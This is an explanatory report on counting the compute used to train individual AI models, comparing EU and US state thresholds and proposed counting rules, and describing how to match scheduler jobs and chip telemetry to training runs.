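# Measuring the computation used by individual AI training runs and checking it against review thresholds

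## Compute thresholds and the records needed to apply them

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations computers perform to produce an AI model. The European Union and several American states use it to decide which models fall under their strictest rules, and AI companies have used it to decide when a model needs new safety tests. Both uses require a single total for each model. But the computers keep records by machine and by hour, for purposes such as scheduling and billing, so a developer has to combine these records to get the total.

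These models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, a program feeds the model text in small pieces (tokens), compares the model's prediction of the next piece with the real one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. A training run is all the work in one stage of training one model. The first stage is pretraining, which uses a vast, general body of text. Later stages include fine-tuning, which uses a smaller, more selective set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers or actions and the training program makes high-scoring ones more likely.

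Almost all of the work in training is multiplication and addition. A single multiplication or addition of numbers that may have a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures the speed of a chip. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25 FLOP.

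### From chips to models

Developers train large models on accelerators, processors such as GPUs and TPUs that do many multiplications at once. Thousands of these chips wired together make up a cluster. To use some of them, an engineer sends a request to the scheduler, the software that allocates the cluster's chips. A request the scheduler accepts is called a job. The scheduler finds free chips, starts the engineer's program on them, and logs who made the request, how many chips the job received, and when it began and ended. The number of chips multiplied by the hours the job ran gives its chip-hours.

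Developing one model may take thousands of jobs. A job ends each time a chip fails, a program crashes, or engineers stop the run to change a setting. A new job then resumes from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the training state. Other jobs test those checkpoints or carry out later stages of training. One cluster may also serve hundreds of projects, including trial runs for designs that will never be released, tests of finished models, and answering customers. A large run may also move from one cluster to another halfway through.

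A scheduler's log is therefore not enough to determine how much computation went into a model, for two reasons. First, the log does not reliably record which model a job belongs to. At best it contains a job name typed in by an engineer, which may make sense only to one team. Second, the log gives chip-hours rather than operations. A chip does little arithmetic while it waits for data or for other chips to finish, but those hours still count, so two jobs with equal chip-hours can differ widely in FLOP.

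Company-wide totals do not fill either gap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, for instance, presents measures of how the company allocates its compute, how much AI research AI performs, and how well people oversee its AI agents. A regulator could use the compute measure to see where a developer puts its resources, but not to determine whether a particular model has passed 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

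### Thresholds in law

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, set the lowest threshold in use, 10^23 FLOP. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds that amount and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The threshold is an indicator, and a model's actual capabilities can override it. For example, a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it only does transcription well, while a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Makers of general-purpose models must provide technical documentation to the authorities, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the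 Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Act itself presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The threshold applies to cumulative computation, which includes more than the first training run. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The provider must also notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. Companies set aside compute for a large run well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pretraining begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, they should notify the Commission then. Otherwise, they should keep tracking actual and expected compute throughout the model's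 life.

A notice must state the amount of compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describe how the provider arrived at it. A provider may argue that its model carries no systemic risk despite the compute, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model as carrying systemic risk on its own initiative and may fine the provider. This became a practical threat on 2 August 2026, when the EU's rules on AI models became enforceable, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

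California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the act defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has started to train such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, so the act can cover a company before its training reaches the threshold.

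The company's duties then depend on its size. Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an online archive of AI laws, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. Unlike the EU, California sets no deadline for announcing that a run has crossed the threshold, but the compute count still determines whether the other duties apply.

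The Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. Under the act, it must consider whether developers can determine before training starts that the law will apply to them, how complex that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A scheduler's log meets none of these criteria unless someone has linked it to models. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November announcement from the Governor of California, sets out state recommendations for compulsory independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, which are not yet law.

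New York and Illinois have passed laws modelled on California's, also with a threshold of 10^26, but neither is in force at the end of 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments aligning New York's RAISE Act with SB 53 on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first American law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Those audits, and the duty of large developers to have a safety framework, begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety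 Law* (2026).

A difference in wording between the Illinois and California definitions could affect when a developer is covered. The engrossed text of the Illinois bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly before final passage, defines a frontier developer as someone who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model using the stated computing power. It omits California's phrase about what the developer "intends to use". Starting a run still counts, but there is more room to argue about a run that starts small and grows. The three states' laws are otherwise similar. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the statutes by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a research organisation in Washington, describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

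### Review thresholds inside companies

Companies also set their own review thresholds, at which their policies require a test, a notice or an approval before work continues. Early policies often set these thresholds as multiples of compute. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for new evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required them after each fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for one at every sixfold increase. Effective compute is raw compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a more efficient training method counts as if the developer had used more chips. All three companies have since rewritten these documents, so the multiples illustrate a type of rule rather than current policy.

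A threshold set as a multiple of an earlier model's compute is harder to apply than a fixed amount. This requires compute totals for both the new model and the last model the company assessed, so an error in the older total shifts the threshold for the new model. If the threshold uses effective compute, someone must also judge how much the algorithms have improved, which cluster logs don't record.

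Other reviews depend on the stage a model has reached. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and before it moves on to release. California's act also requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively within the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a pause of some days between the end of a new model's training and its first use in AI capabilities research, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

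A company can require reviews at set stages, such as before staff use, without counting FLOP. It does need to know which model a checkpoint belongs to, which is half of the work of measuring compute. Stage reviews also tend to come late. A compute threshold can take effect in the middle of a run, when changing course is still cheap, whereas a review before staff use comes after the money has been spent and when colleagues are waiting for the model.

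A third possible trigger is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the raw model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories adopt "common limits" based partly on loss and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. Kaplan objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Figures in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) support his objection. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and GPT-4.5 scored 137. Cumulative compute is a better measure in this one respect because it includes the operations used in reinforcement learning.

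A developer's internal compute thresholds can have legal force in California. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with the framework it has published, and forbids it to make materially false or misleading statements about that compliance. If a developer promises in its framework to run a test at a given amount of compute, and then miscounts the compute it has used, it can breach the act.

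### Models near the line

The accuracy needed to apply these rules depends on how close real models come to the thresholds. For years outsiders could only guess, because the large laboratories keep their training compute secret. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people overestimate the computation behind the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that many took considerably less.

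McCandlish later clarified that his figure includes post-training (the stages after pretraining, including reinforcement learning), according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. This account is second-hand, though the post links to his message. If it is right, his total covers roughly the stages that SB 53 lists, which makes the claim stronger than if it covered only pretraining. The total may still differ from a legal count in details such as how to treat data that other models generated for the training.

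In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" makes the statement consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov publishes estimates of model sizes, and his revisions show how little outsiders can learn about training compute. He had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3×10^26 FLOP in their initial training, three times the Californian threshold, but he now thinks that several of them probably fell below it.

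In California, a model trained with 1.1×10^26 FLOP is a frontier model but one trained with 9×10^25 is not, so an error of about 20 per cent in the count can be enough to misclassify a model. A developer that leaves out a long stage of reinforcement learning can easily make a larger error. A rough estimate would be enough if all large models used 10^27 FLOP. McCandlish gave no figure for any single model, so outsiders cannot say how many Claude models are within 20 per cent of the threshold, but his statement makes it likely that some of the most capable models in the world are below it, and others perhaps not far above it.

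In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, McCandlish argues that much recent progress came from better algorithms, that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone can miss capable models, and that rules should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, which it expects would cover more of its own models. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single training run, although it would still need enormous compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

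This is a serious objection to using compute as a measure of danger, but counting compute remains just as necessary. A lower threshold would cover more models, each needing its own total, and many would come from smaller projects that share clusters and keep poorer records. If regulators one day combine compute with capability tests, they will still need the compute figure to decide whom to test.

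### The example run

The calculations are easier to follow with numbers attached. Take an invented model, the example run. It has 2×10^11 active parameters, meaning weights that it uses for each token, and its developer pretrains it on 6×10^13 tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token, so pretraining takes

6 × (2×10^11) × (6×10^13) = 7.2×10^25 FLOP.

Each of the developer's chips has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and achieves 40 per cent of that on useful work, or 4×10^14 FLOP/s. Dividing the total by this speed gives 1.8×10^11 chip-seconds, or 50 million chip-hours. If the developer uses 25,000 chips, together they perform 10^19 operations per second, and pretraining takes about 83 days without interruptions. The developer's most important review threshold is 10^26 FLOP, but the run also passes lower thresholds.

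| Threshold | Rule | When the example run (invented) reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU, indicator of a general-purpose model | After about 3 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU, presumption of systemic risk | After about 12 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | California; New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027 | Not during pretraining, which ends at 72 per cent of the threshold |

If a developer adds up its logs at the end of each month, and a run that began on the first passes 10^25 FLOP on the twelfth, the developer learns this on about the thirtieth, more than two weeks late. The time limit for telling the Commission began even earlier, before the first job started, when the developer knew that its plan implied 7.2×10^25 FLOP.

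The 10^26 threshold raises a different problem. Pretraining leaves 2.8×10^25 FLOP below the threshold, which the same chips would use in 32 more days at the same speed. No single job comes close to that amount. But a second team may take the finished weights to another cluster for reinforcement learning, under its own job names, while a third team extends the pretraining on newer text. Each team sees only its own modest project, so only a running total of the compute used on the model by all teams will show that they are about to exceed the threshold together.

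The developer therefore needs to estimate the training computation for the whole model before the first job starts, then update a running total often enough for a review to happen while the training can still be changed or stopped. It also needs to list the jobs included in that total so that an auditor can check the sum.

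## Deciding which computation counts

A developer needs a counting rule before it measures anything, because the rule determines which jobs it has to label and keep apart. For example, a training job might pause every thousand steps to test the model on exam questions. If the rule excludes testing, the developer has to record the computation used in those tests separately, because it cannot recover that figure later from the scheduler's log.

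### Five texts compared

Five texts contain full or partial rules for deciding which computation counts. One is a law, one is a regulator's interpretation of a law, and three are proposals without legal force.

The European Commission gives the most detailed rule, in the annex to its July 2025 guidelines. For the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, a provider should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, including anything that directly contributes to updating the weights. The Commission also lists work that a provider need not count, and warns that the list may change as technology evolves. For models without systemic risk, "training compute" means only the computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. A provider that generates much of its own training data could therefore count more compute for the 10^25 threshold than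 for the 10^23 threshold, for the same model.

The European Commission changed its criterion for excluding compute while drafting its guidelines. In the *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), an April working paper, the Commission's AI Office proposed excluding activities that come before the large pretraining run, such as prototyping, small test runs and the search for good training settings. The final annex instead excludes compute that improves the model only through lessons that people learn from it. If engineers stop halfway through pretraining to compare two settings, the final annex can exclude that experiment, but the draft would not have, because the experiment does not come before the run.

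*California SB 53* (2025) is the only binding text of the five, and the shortest on this subject. It uses the words "shall include" to introduce the stages that count, from the original run to later modifications, so the list sets only a minimum. The act does not mention synthetic data (training data that a model generates), experiments or evaluations. A developer could argue that a discarded experiment does not count because it was never used to train the model, and the state could reply that the list is not complete. The yearly review of the act's definitions might eventually settle this, since the Department of Technology must recommend updates that reflect widely accepted national and international standards. But its recommendations go to the legislature and do not change the law by themselves.

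The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* of May 2024 that the total leave out discarded versions of a model and recomputation, which means repeating calculations during training to save memory. The Forum would accept any approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. If several variants of one model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best of them in a given period, such as six months. The brief describes these variants as post-trained but does not state whether post-training itself counts.

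*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for doubtful activities. Under this test, computation counts if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates inputs for training that depend on the model's current state. Outside experts wrote the report for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

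Their example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why both questions are necessary. The program used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to search for each move, but only about 10^11 FLOP to train on that move. A rule that counted only weight updates would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. The search counts under the second question because it started from the program's own current play and would have been much less useful for training a different model.

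*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the computation that a developer uses for data, training, supporting software and testing during a project to make a model. It would exempt open models and data that the developer obtains free from others, as well as work that only reduces risks to society. To prevent a company from publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as exempt, regulators may want to count open resources that the same developer released recently, for example within six months.

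In the table, "silent" means that the text does not mention the activity.

| Activity | European Commission (10^25 threshold) | SB 53 | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Silent | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Silent | Counts | Counts |
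| Synthetic data | Generation counts, discarded samples included, unless the data is public | Silent | Silent | Excluded if reusable for other models | Counts, unless open and free from others |
| Teacher models (whose outputs train the final model) | Their training is excluded | Silent | Silent | Running them counts; their earlier training does not | Their training counts, unless open and free from others |
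| Reward models (which score outputs during training) | Their training is excluded | Silent | Silent | Running them counts; training counts only if both models train together | Silent by name; count under the general rule |
| Discarded branches | Silent by name; excluded if only people learned from them | Silent | Excluded | Excluded | Count |
| Failed experiments | Excluded if only people learned from them | Silent | Excluded if they are versions of the model; otherwise silent | Excluded | Count if part of the project |
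| Evaluations | Excluded if purely diagnostic | Silent | Silent | Silent by name; excluded by the test | Count, unless they only reduce risk |
| Safety training | Silent by name; counts as weight updates | Silent on purpose; counts as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Silent | Counts | Excluded if it adds no capability |
| Recomputation | Excluded | Silent | Excluded | Silent in the guidance on measurement | Counts |

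Pretraining is the only activity that clearly counts under all five rules, so the choice of rule can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. In the example run, pretraining takes 7.2×10^25 FLOP. In this extension of the example, which uses more invented figures, the developer also spends 2.4×10^25 FLOP on small trial runs to choose the design, 6×10^24 on a branch that tries a different mix of data for 5×10^12 tokens before engineers abandon it, and 10^24 on ordinary performance tests. Under the test that Erben and colleagues propose, the total is still 7.2×10^25 FLOP. Under the principles of Casper and colleagues, it is 1.03×10^26 FLOP, which is above the 10^26 threshold. Under SB 53, the developer cannot be certain which total is correct.

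### Discarded branches and failed experiments

A branch is a copy of the model, taken from a checkpoint, that engineers train differently from the main run. If they abandon the branch, the computation up to the checkpoint still counts under every rule, because the final model was also trained from that checkpoint. People disagree about whether to count the computation used to train the branch after the checkpoint, and the computation used in smaller experiments that developers run to choose a design.

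Casper and colleagues want the computation used on rejected versions of a model to count. Developers usually train, test and retrain until they are satisfied, or train several versions and keep the best one. The rejected versions pass no weights to the final model, but they are integral to how the developer arrived at it. Exempting them would give a developer that wants a low total a reason to move work into the exempt category. They criticise the Forum's brief on these grounds, arguing that its exclusions would let developers leave large parts of the development process out of the total.

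The main example from Casper and colleagues is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. They say this figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from the same company that served as a teacher for V3. The example is good evidence that a narrow count can mislead, but weaker evidence about discarded branches, because a teacher's outputs are used to train the final model, unlike those of an abandoned branch. Casper and colleagues also do not suggest that DeepSeek was trying to stay below a legal threshold.

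The loopholes other researchers have identified follow the same pattern. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four ways to get a more capable model for less counted compute: heavy fine-tuning, reuse of an existing model, enlargement of a trained model, and extra computation when the model answers questions. They estimate that reuse can save up to about ten times the training compute, and enlargement between 20 and 76 per cent, though the estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. In the first three cases, the final model inherits weights or learns from another model's outputs. Their examples do not include discarded branches. The gaming argument is therefore strong when the product of uncounted work ends up in the model, but much weaker otherwise.

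An exception applies when a developer trains several versions to choose between them. The European Commission accepts this reasoning for synthetic data. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the 10. The same could apply to a developer that trains ten branches and keeps one, though the Commission does not discuss that case. Its exclusion covers compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", which fits a failed experiment whose results an engineer reads. It fits less well when a program compares the branches and picks the winner, or when AI agents design the experiments and draw the conclusions.

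Still, counting all ten branches in full would exaggerate how much the chosen model gained from them. The best of the ten models is probably a little better than the average one, but it received only one run's worth of training.

Those who would exclude discarded work give two reasons. The Frontier Model Forum argues that information from a discarded branch is not explicitly included in the final model. Erben and colleagues argue that such branches advance the field in general rather than any one model, much as earlier research does. The second reason is not convincing when a company keeps the work secret. If engineers test two data mixes halfway through a run and continue with the better one, the test benefits that company and, first of all, that model.

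A better reason to exclude experiments is that their compute is less directly related to a model's capability. Regulators use training compute because it helps to predict what a model can do. Erben and colleagues base this on data from 231 language models, which predict text better the more compute was used to train them. If experiments counted, a developer that wasted half its compute on bad ideas would appear to have a more capable model than a competitor that got the same result at the first attempt. Totals that included experiments would also be hard to compare with those for older models, most of which leave them out.

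Experiments are also hard to assign to a model. A trial run may inform several later models, or none. Counting it in full toward each model would count the same computation several times, and none of the five texts gives a formula for dividing it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that basic research is a grey area because a company's projects are never completely isolated from one another. This also weakens their case against gaming, because under their rule a developer that wanted a low total could assign its experiments to a different project, which is no harder than labeling a branch as discarded.

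An outsider would have trouble checking either label. More broadly, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a paper on using chips to enforce AI rules, compares three jurisdictions and finds that all of them rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them. Casper and colleagues would deal with this by requiring itemised reports in which developers justify each exemption to an auditor. That remedy works equally well with a narrower rule.

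On balance, it makes sense to exclude the compute used for discarded branches and exploratory experiments from a threshold meant to track capability, as long as nothing from them returns to the model. But engineers may later merge a discarded branch into the main model, start a new model from it, or use it to generate training data. Its compute may then count, depending on the rule, so the developer will need a figure for it.

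While two branches of a training run are still in progress, the developer does not yet know which it will keep. It can calculate a separate total for each branch, counting the shared computation before the split and the branch's own computation since, rather than adding the two together. If it compares the larger total with the threshold, it will get its warning in time whichever branch it keeps.

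The excluded work still matters. If Kaplan is right about how much compute experiments will need, a narrow count could leave out a great deal of computation. A regulator that wants to know how much a company invests in AI development should ask for that figure separately.

### Evaluations and safety training

If the computation used to test a model for dangerous abilities counts toward a threshold, developers have a small reason to test less. The European Commission avoids this by excluding all purely diagnostic work, including evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave). Casper and colleagues count testing as part of development but exempt tests that serve only to reduce risk, such as tests for threats to national security.

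The Commission's version is easier to apply because the developer does not have to explain why it ran a test. A single job often measures mathematics, coding and knowledge of weapons one after another, and under the exemption that Casper and colleagues propose, someone would have to split up that job. But under the Commission's wording, a test is no longer "purely" diagnostic if engineers use its scores to reward the model during reinforcement learning, because the test is then part of the training. This applies even if the program is identical to one that the evaluation team uses.

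Safety training changes the model, and researchers disagree about whether to count the computation it uses. Casper and colleagues would exclude training whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, provided that it does not also make the model more capable. Because developers may describe ordinary improvements as safety work, Casper and colleagues would require a rigorous justification that an auditor can check. Erben and colleagues oppose any such exemption. They argue that safety and capability are often difficult to separate, that safety techniques can themselves add capability, and that exemptions based on a technique's intended result would make the definition of cumulative compute less coherent.

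Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, an explanatory passage, could be read as allowing some of the exemption. It says the count covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities" of a model, and a provider could claim that it trained its model to refuse requests in order to limit those capabilities. The Commission's annex rules out most such claims, because it says any compute that directly contributes to updating the weights should count, whatever its purpose.

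The amounts of computation involved are usually tiny. Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. Its developers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This took about 5×10^20 FLOP, or about one 80,000th of the 4×10^25 FLOP used to train the original model. Developers can use similar methods to teach a model to refuse requests.

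The example run gives a similar result. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests on 10^9 tokens (an invented figure) would take 6 × (2×10^11) × 10^9 = 1.2×10^21 FLOP, or about 0.001 per cent of the 10^26 threshold. Counting so little computation would not lead a developer to skip this training. Proving to an auditor that the training added no capability could well take more computation than an exemption would remove from the count, since someone would have to test the model thoroughly before and after.

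The Tülu case also supports the objection that small amounts of training can affect capability. The model's average score across a set of tests was 58.2 after fine-tuning alone and 61.2 with preference training added. A developer therefore cannot assume that a stage has no effect just because it used little compute. The case does not show that refusal training makes models more capable, because the preference training was not purely for safety.

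The case for counting safety training is stronger at present. The disincentive that worries Casper and colleagues would arise if safety training grew to, say, a tenth of a model's compute and pushed models over a threshold. Regulators would notice this change only if developers recorded safety training separately.

The same problem arises when developers filter data before training. Casper and colleagues would exempt the computation used to remove child sexual abuse material but count the computation used to select high-quality text. One small model may do both as it processes each page. Erben and colleagues avoid the question by excluding all data preprocessing.

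### One record for several rules

A developer that sells models in Europe and California already has to apply two of these rules, and its own policy may contain a third. The rules may also change when regulators review them or a court interprets them. A developer that has kept only one total for each model would then have to reconstruct which computation the total included, perhaps years later.

The practical solution is to record every activity separately, whether or not it counts today, and to apply the rules afterwards. If C is the compute used for one activity, and w is 1 when a rule counts that activity and 0 when it does not, then

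total under the rule = sum of w × C over all activities.

The values of C are measured, so only the values of w change from one rule to another. With the invented figures above, a rule that counts discarded branches but not trial runs or tests gives 7.2×10^25 + 6×10^24 = 7.8×10^25 FLOP. Anyone with the record can calculate this total without going back to the cluster's logs.

To set w correctly, the developer needs to know more than the name of the activity. For a branch, it must know which checkpoint the branch started from and whether any later job used its weights or outputs. For synthetic data, it must know who generated the data and whether the data is public, and it must record the compute used for both accepted and rejected samples. If it claims that some work only reduced risk, it should write down the reason at the time. The person who launches a job usually knows these details,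 which an accountant would not know two years later.

Researchers already keep records of this kind on a small scale. The compute disclosure in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the original study's 48,000 GPU-hours into four entries: 32,000 for the main series of experiments, 10,000 for tests of synthetic data, 5,000 for scaling experiments and a validation run, and 1,000 for failed runs, pilots and the search for settings. Generating the synthetic data took a further 3,500 GPU-hours and about $2,800 in fees for other companies' models. One limit of the method is that a customer who pays for a model's answers does not learn how many operations they took. Another is scale, since the example run's pretraining alone would use 50 million chip-hours, roughly a thousand times as many as this study, and far more people would be launching jobs.

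Published totals are often less useful. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) excludes recomputation, evaluation, unused generations and work lost after restarts, among other things, from its estimates. The paper states these exclusions openly, and they are reasonable for comparing training methods. The Commission would also let a provider omit recomputation and evaluation, but it counts discarded synthetic data, which may include unused generations. Readers therefore can't derive the Commission's total from the published one without another figure.

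Erben and colleagues would reduce the burden of record-keeping by letting developers leave out minor activities that together use less than 20 per cent of total training compute, unless the authority asks for them. They reason that thresholds work on a scale of tenfold differences, so a fifth matters little. But it can matter near a threshold. If a developer reports 8.5×10^25 FLOP after leaving out a fifth of the real total, the training actually used about 1.06×10^26, enough to cross a threshold of 10^26. Developers can know that the omitted work stays below 20 per cent only if they have at least a rough figure for each part, so it is safer to use the allowance to shorten the report than to stop keeping the records.

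A job that does two kinds of work, such as training with a test every thousand steps, can have separate records for each if the training program logs when each part starts and ends.

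## Linking scheduler jobs to training runs

A cluster keeps its records by job, so a developer that wants a separate computation figure for each activity has to match jobs to activities. It does this by combining the scheduler's log with measurements from the chips and notes that the training program saves about its work.

### Three kinds of record

| Record | Typical fields | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
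| Scheduler log | Job number, user, account, job name, servers, start time, end time, exit state | Does not identify the model |
| Chip telemetry | Chip identifier, server, time, activity, power, memory use | Does not identify the job unless software adds its number |
| Job metadata | Run name, code version, configuration, checkpoint read, checkpoints written, tokens processed | Exists only if the training program saves it |

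Many clusters use Slurm, a free scheduler from the company SchedMD. SchedMD's manual for *sacct*, the command that reports on past jobs, lists more than a hundred fields, including all those in the first row of the table, but has no field for the AI model. The exit state shows how a job ended, such as by finishing, crashing, running out of time or losing a server. The account usually stands for a team or a budget. In an example from SchedMD, the accounts "chemistry" and "physics" belong to a larger account called "science". Similarly, an AI company's pretraining account could cover several models.

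These fields reveal little about what a job did. *OmniPilot* (2026), a study of how to run language models efficiently on shared clusters, collected the Slurm records of 500,000 jobs along with measurements of how busy the chips were. The researchers could identify only 903 jobs as likely to involve vLLM, a common program for running language models. For privacy reasons, they chose not to read the scripts that started the jobs. A developer can read its own scripts, but only if it has kept them.

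Telemetry consists of the measurements that chips report while they work. A typical reading gives the activity of one chip on one server at one moment (converting activity into a count of operations is a separate problem). Readings take up little space. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) recorded them every second on a large academic cluster, and the compressed files came to between 20 and 100 megabytes per server per day. If the example run's 25,000 chips sit in servers of eight (another invented figure), the readings for all of pretraining would take up 5 to 26 terabytes at that rate. A developer has no good reason to delete the readings before an auditor might ask for them.

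Only the job metadata describes the model. The training program loads a checkpoint and counts the tokens it processes, so it can easily save the checkpoint's name and the token count with the job number. If it doesn't, someone has to reconstruct them later from file names and scripts.

### The matching procedure

The procedure has six steps:

1. Give every job a run identifier when an engineer submits it.
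2. Assign each telemetry reading to a job, using the server, the chip and the time.
3. Assign each job to a run, using the identifier.
4. If a job has no identifier, infer its run from the checkpoints it read and wrote.
5. Add up the chip-hours by run, then by stage and by model.
6. List the jobs and readings that remain unmatched, with their chip-hours.

The identifier should be a code, such as EX-P1, from a central register rather than a description typed by an engineer. For each code, the register lists the model, stage, starting checkpoint and type of activity, which the developer needs to apply a counting rule. If a team renames its model, it can update the register without changing thousands of job records. The software that submits jobs should reject any job that lacks a valid code from the register.

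Several Slurm fields could hold the code. One is the workload characterization key, an arbitrary string for grouping jobs across accounts, which sacct can use to select jobs. The comment field is riskier because Slurm keeps comments in its job records only if an administrator enables this, and people can edit them afterwards.

Other clusters run Kubernetes, a system that assigns programs to machines. Its users can attach labels to jobs, which are pairs such as "run" and "EX-P1". Kubernetes' *Labels and Selectors* describes a query that finds everything without a given label, so a developer can list the jobs that have no run label at any time. Users can change labels later, so the developer should copy the identifier to a separate log when the job starts. Kubernetes' *Recommended Labels* suggests a common set of labels but notes that none of the core tools require them. A developer that wants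 a run identifier on every job has to enforce this itself.

### Joining telemetry to jobs

A reading from chip c on server s at time t belongs to job j if

the scheduler had assigned chip c on server s to job j, and start of j ≤ t < end of j.

The researchers who studied idle chips joined their records in this way, so each second of a chip's activity belonged to one job. In Slurm, however, sacct reports only which servers a job used and how many chips it had, not which chips. This makes no difference for the largest jobs. On the training cluster in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025), large jobs requested chips in multiples of eight, so no two of them shared a server. Smaller jobs may share a server, and then the developer needs a record of which chips each job received. Maret found no such information in Slurm by default and asked the Slurm users'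 mailing list about it in *How do you guys track which GPU is used by which job ?* (2024). Another user pointed to an extra step that creates the mapping files.

A more reliable method is to add the job number to each reading when it is taken. *Jobstats* (Plazonic, Halverson and Comi, 2023) describes a free system that does this in a Princeton University data centre with 500 GPUs. When a job starts, a short script writes the job number and the user's number into a file for each GPU. The monitoring program reads that file whenever it takes a measurement, and a central database collects the results every 30 seconds. The database keeps detailed readings for several months. When the job ends, a second script writes a summary of them into the job's Slurm record for long-term storage.

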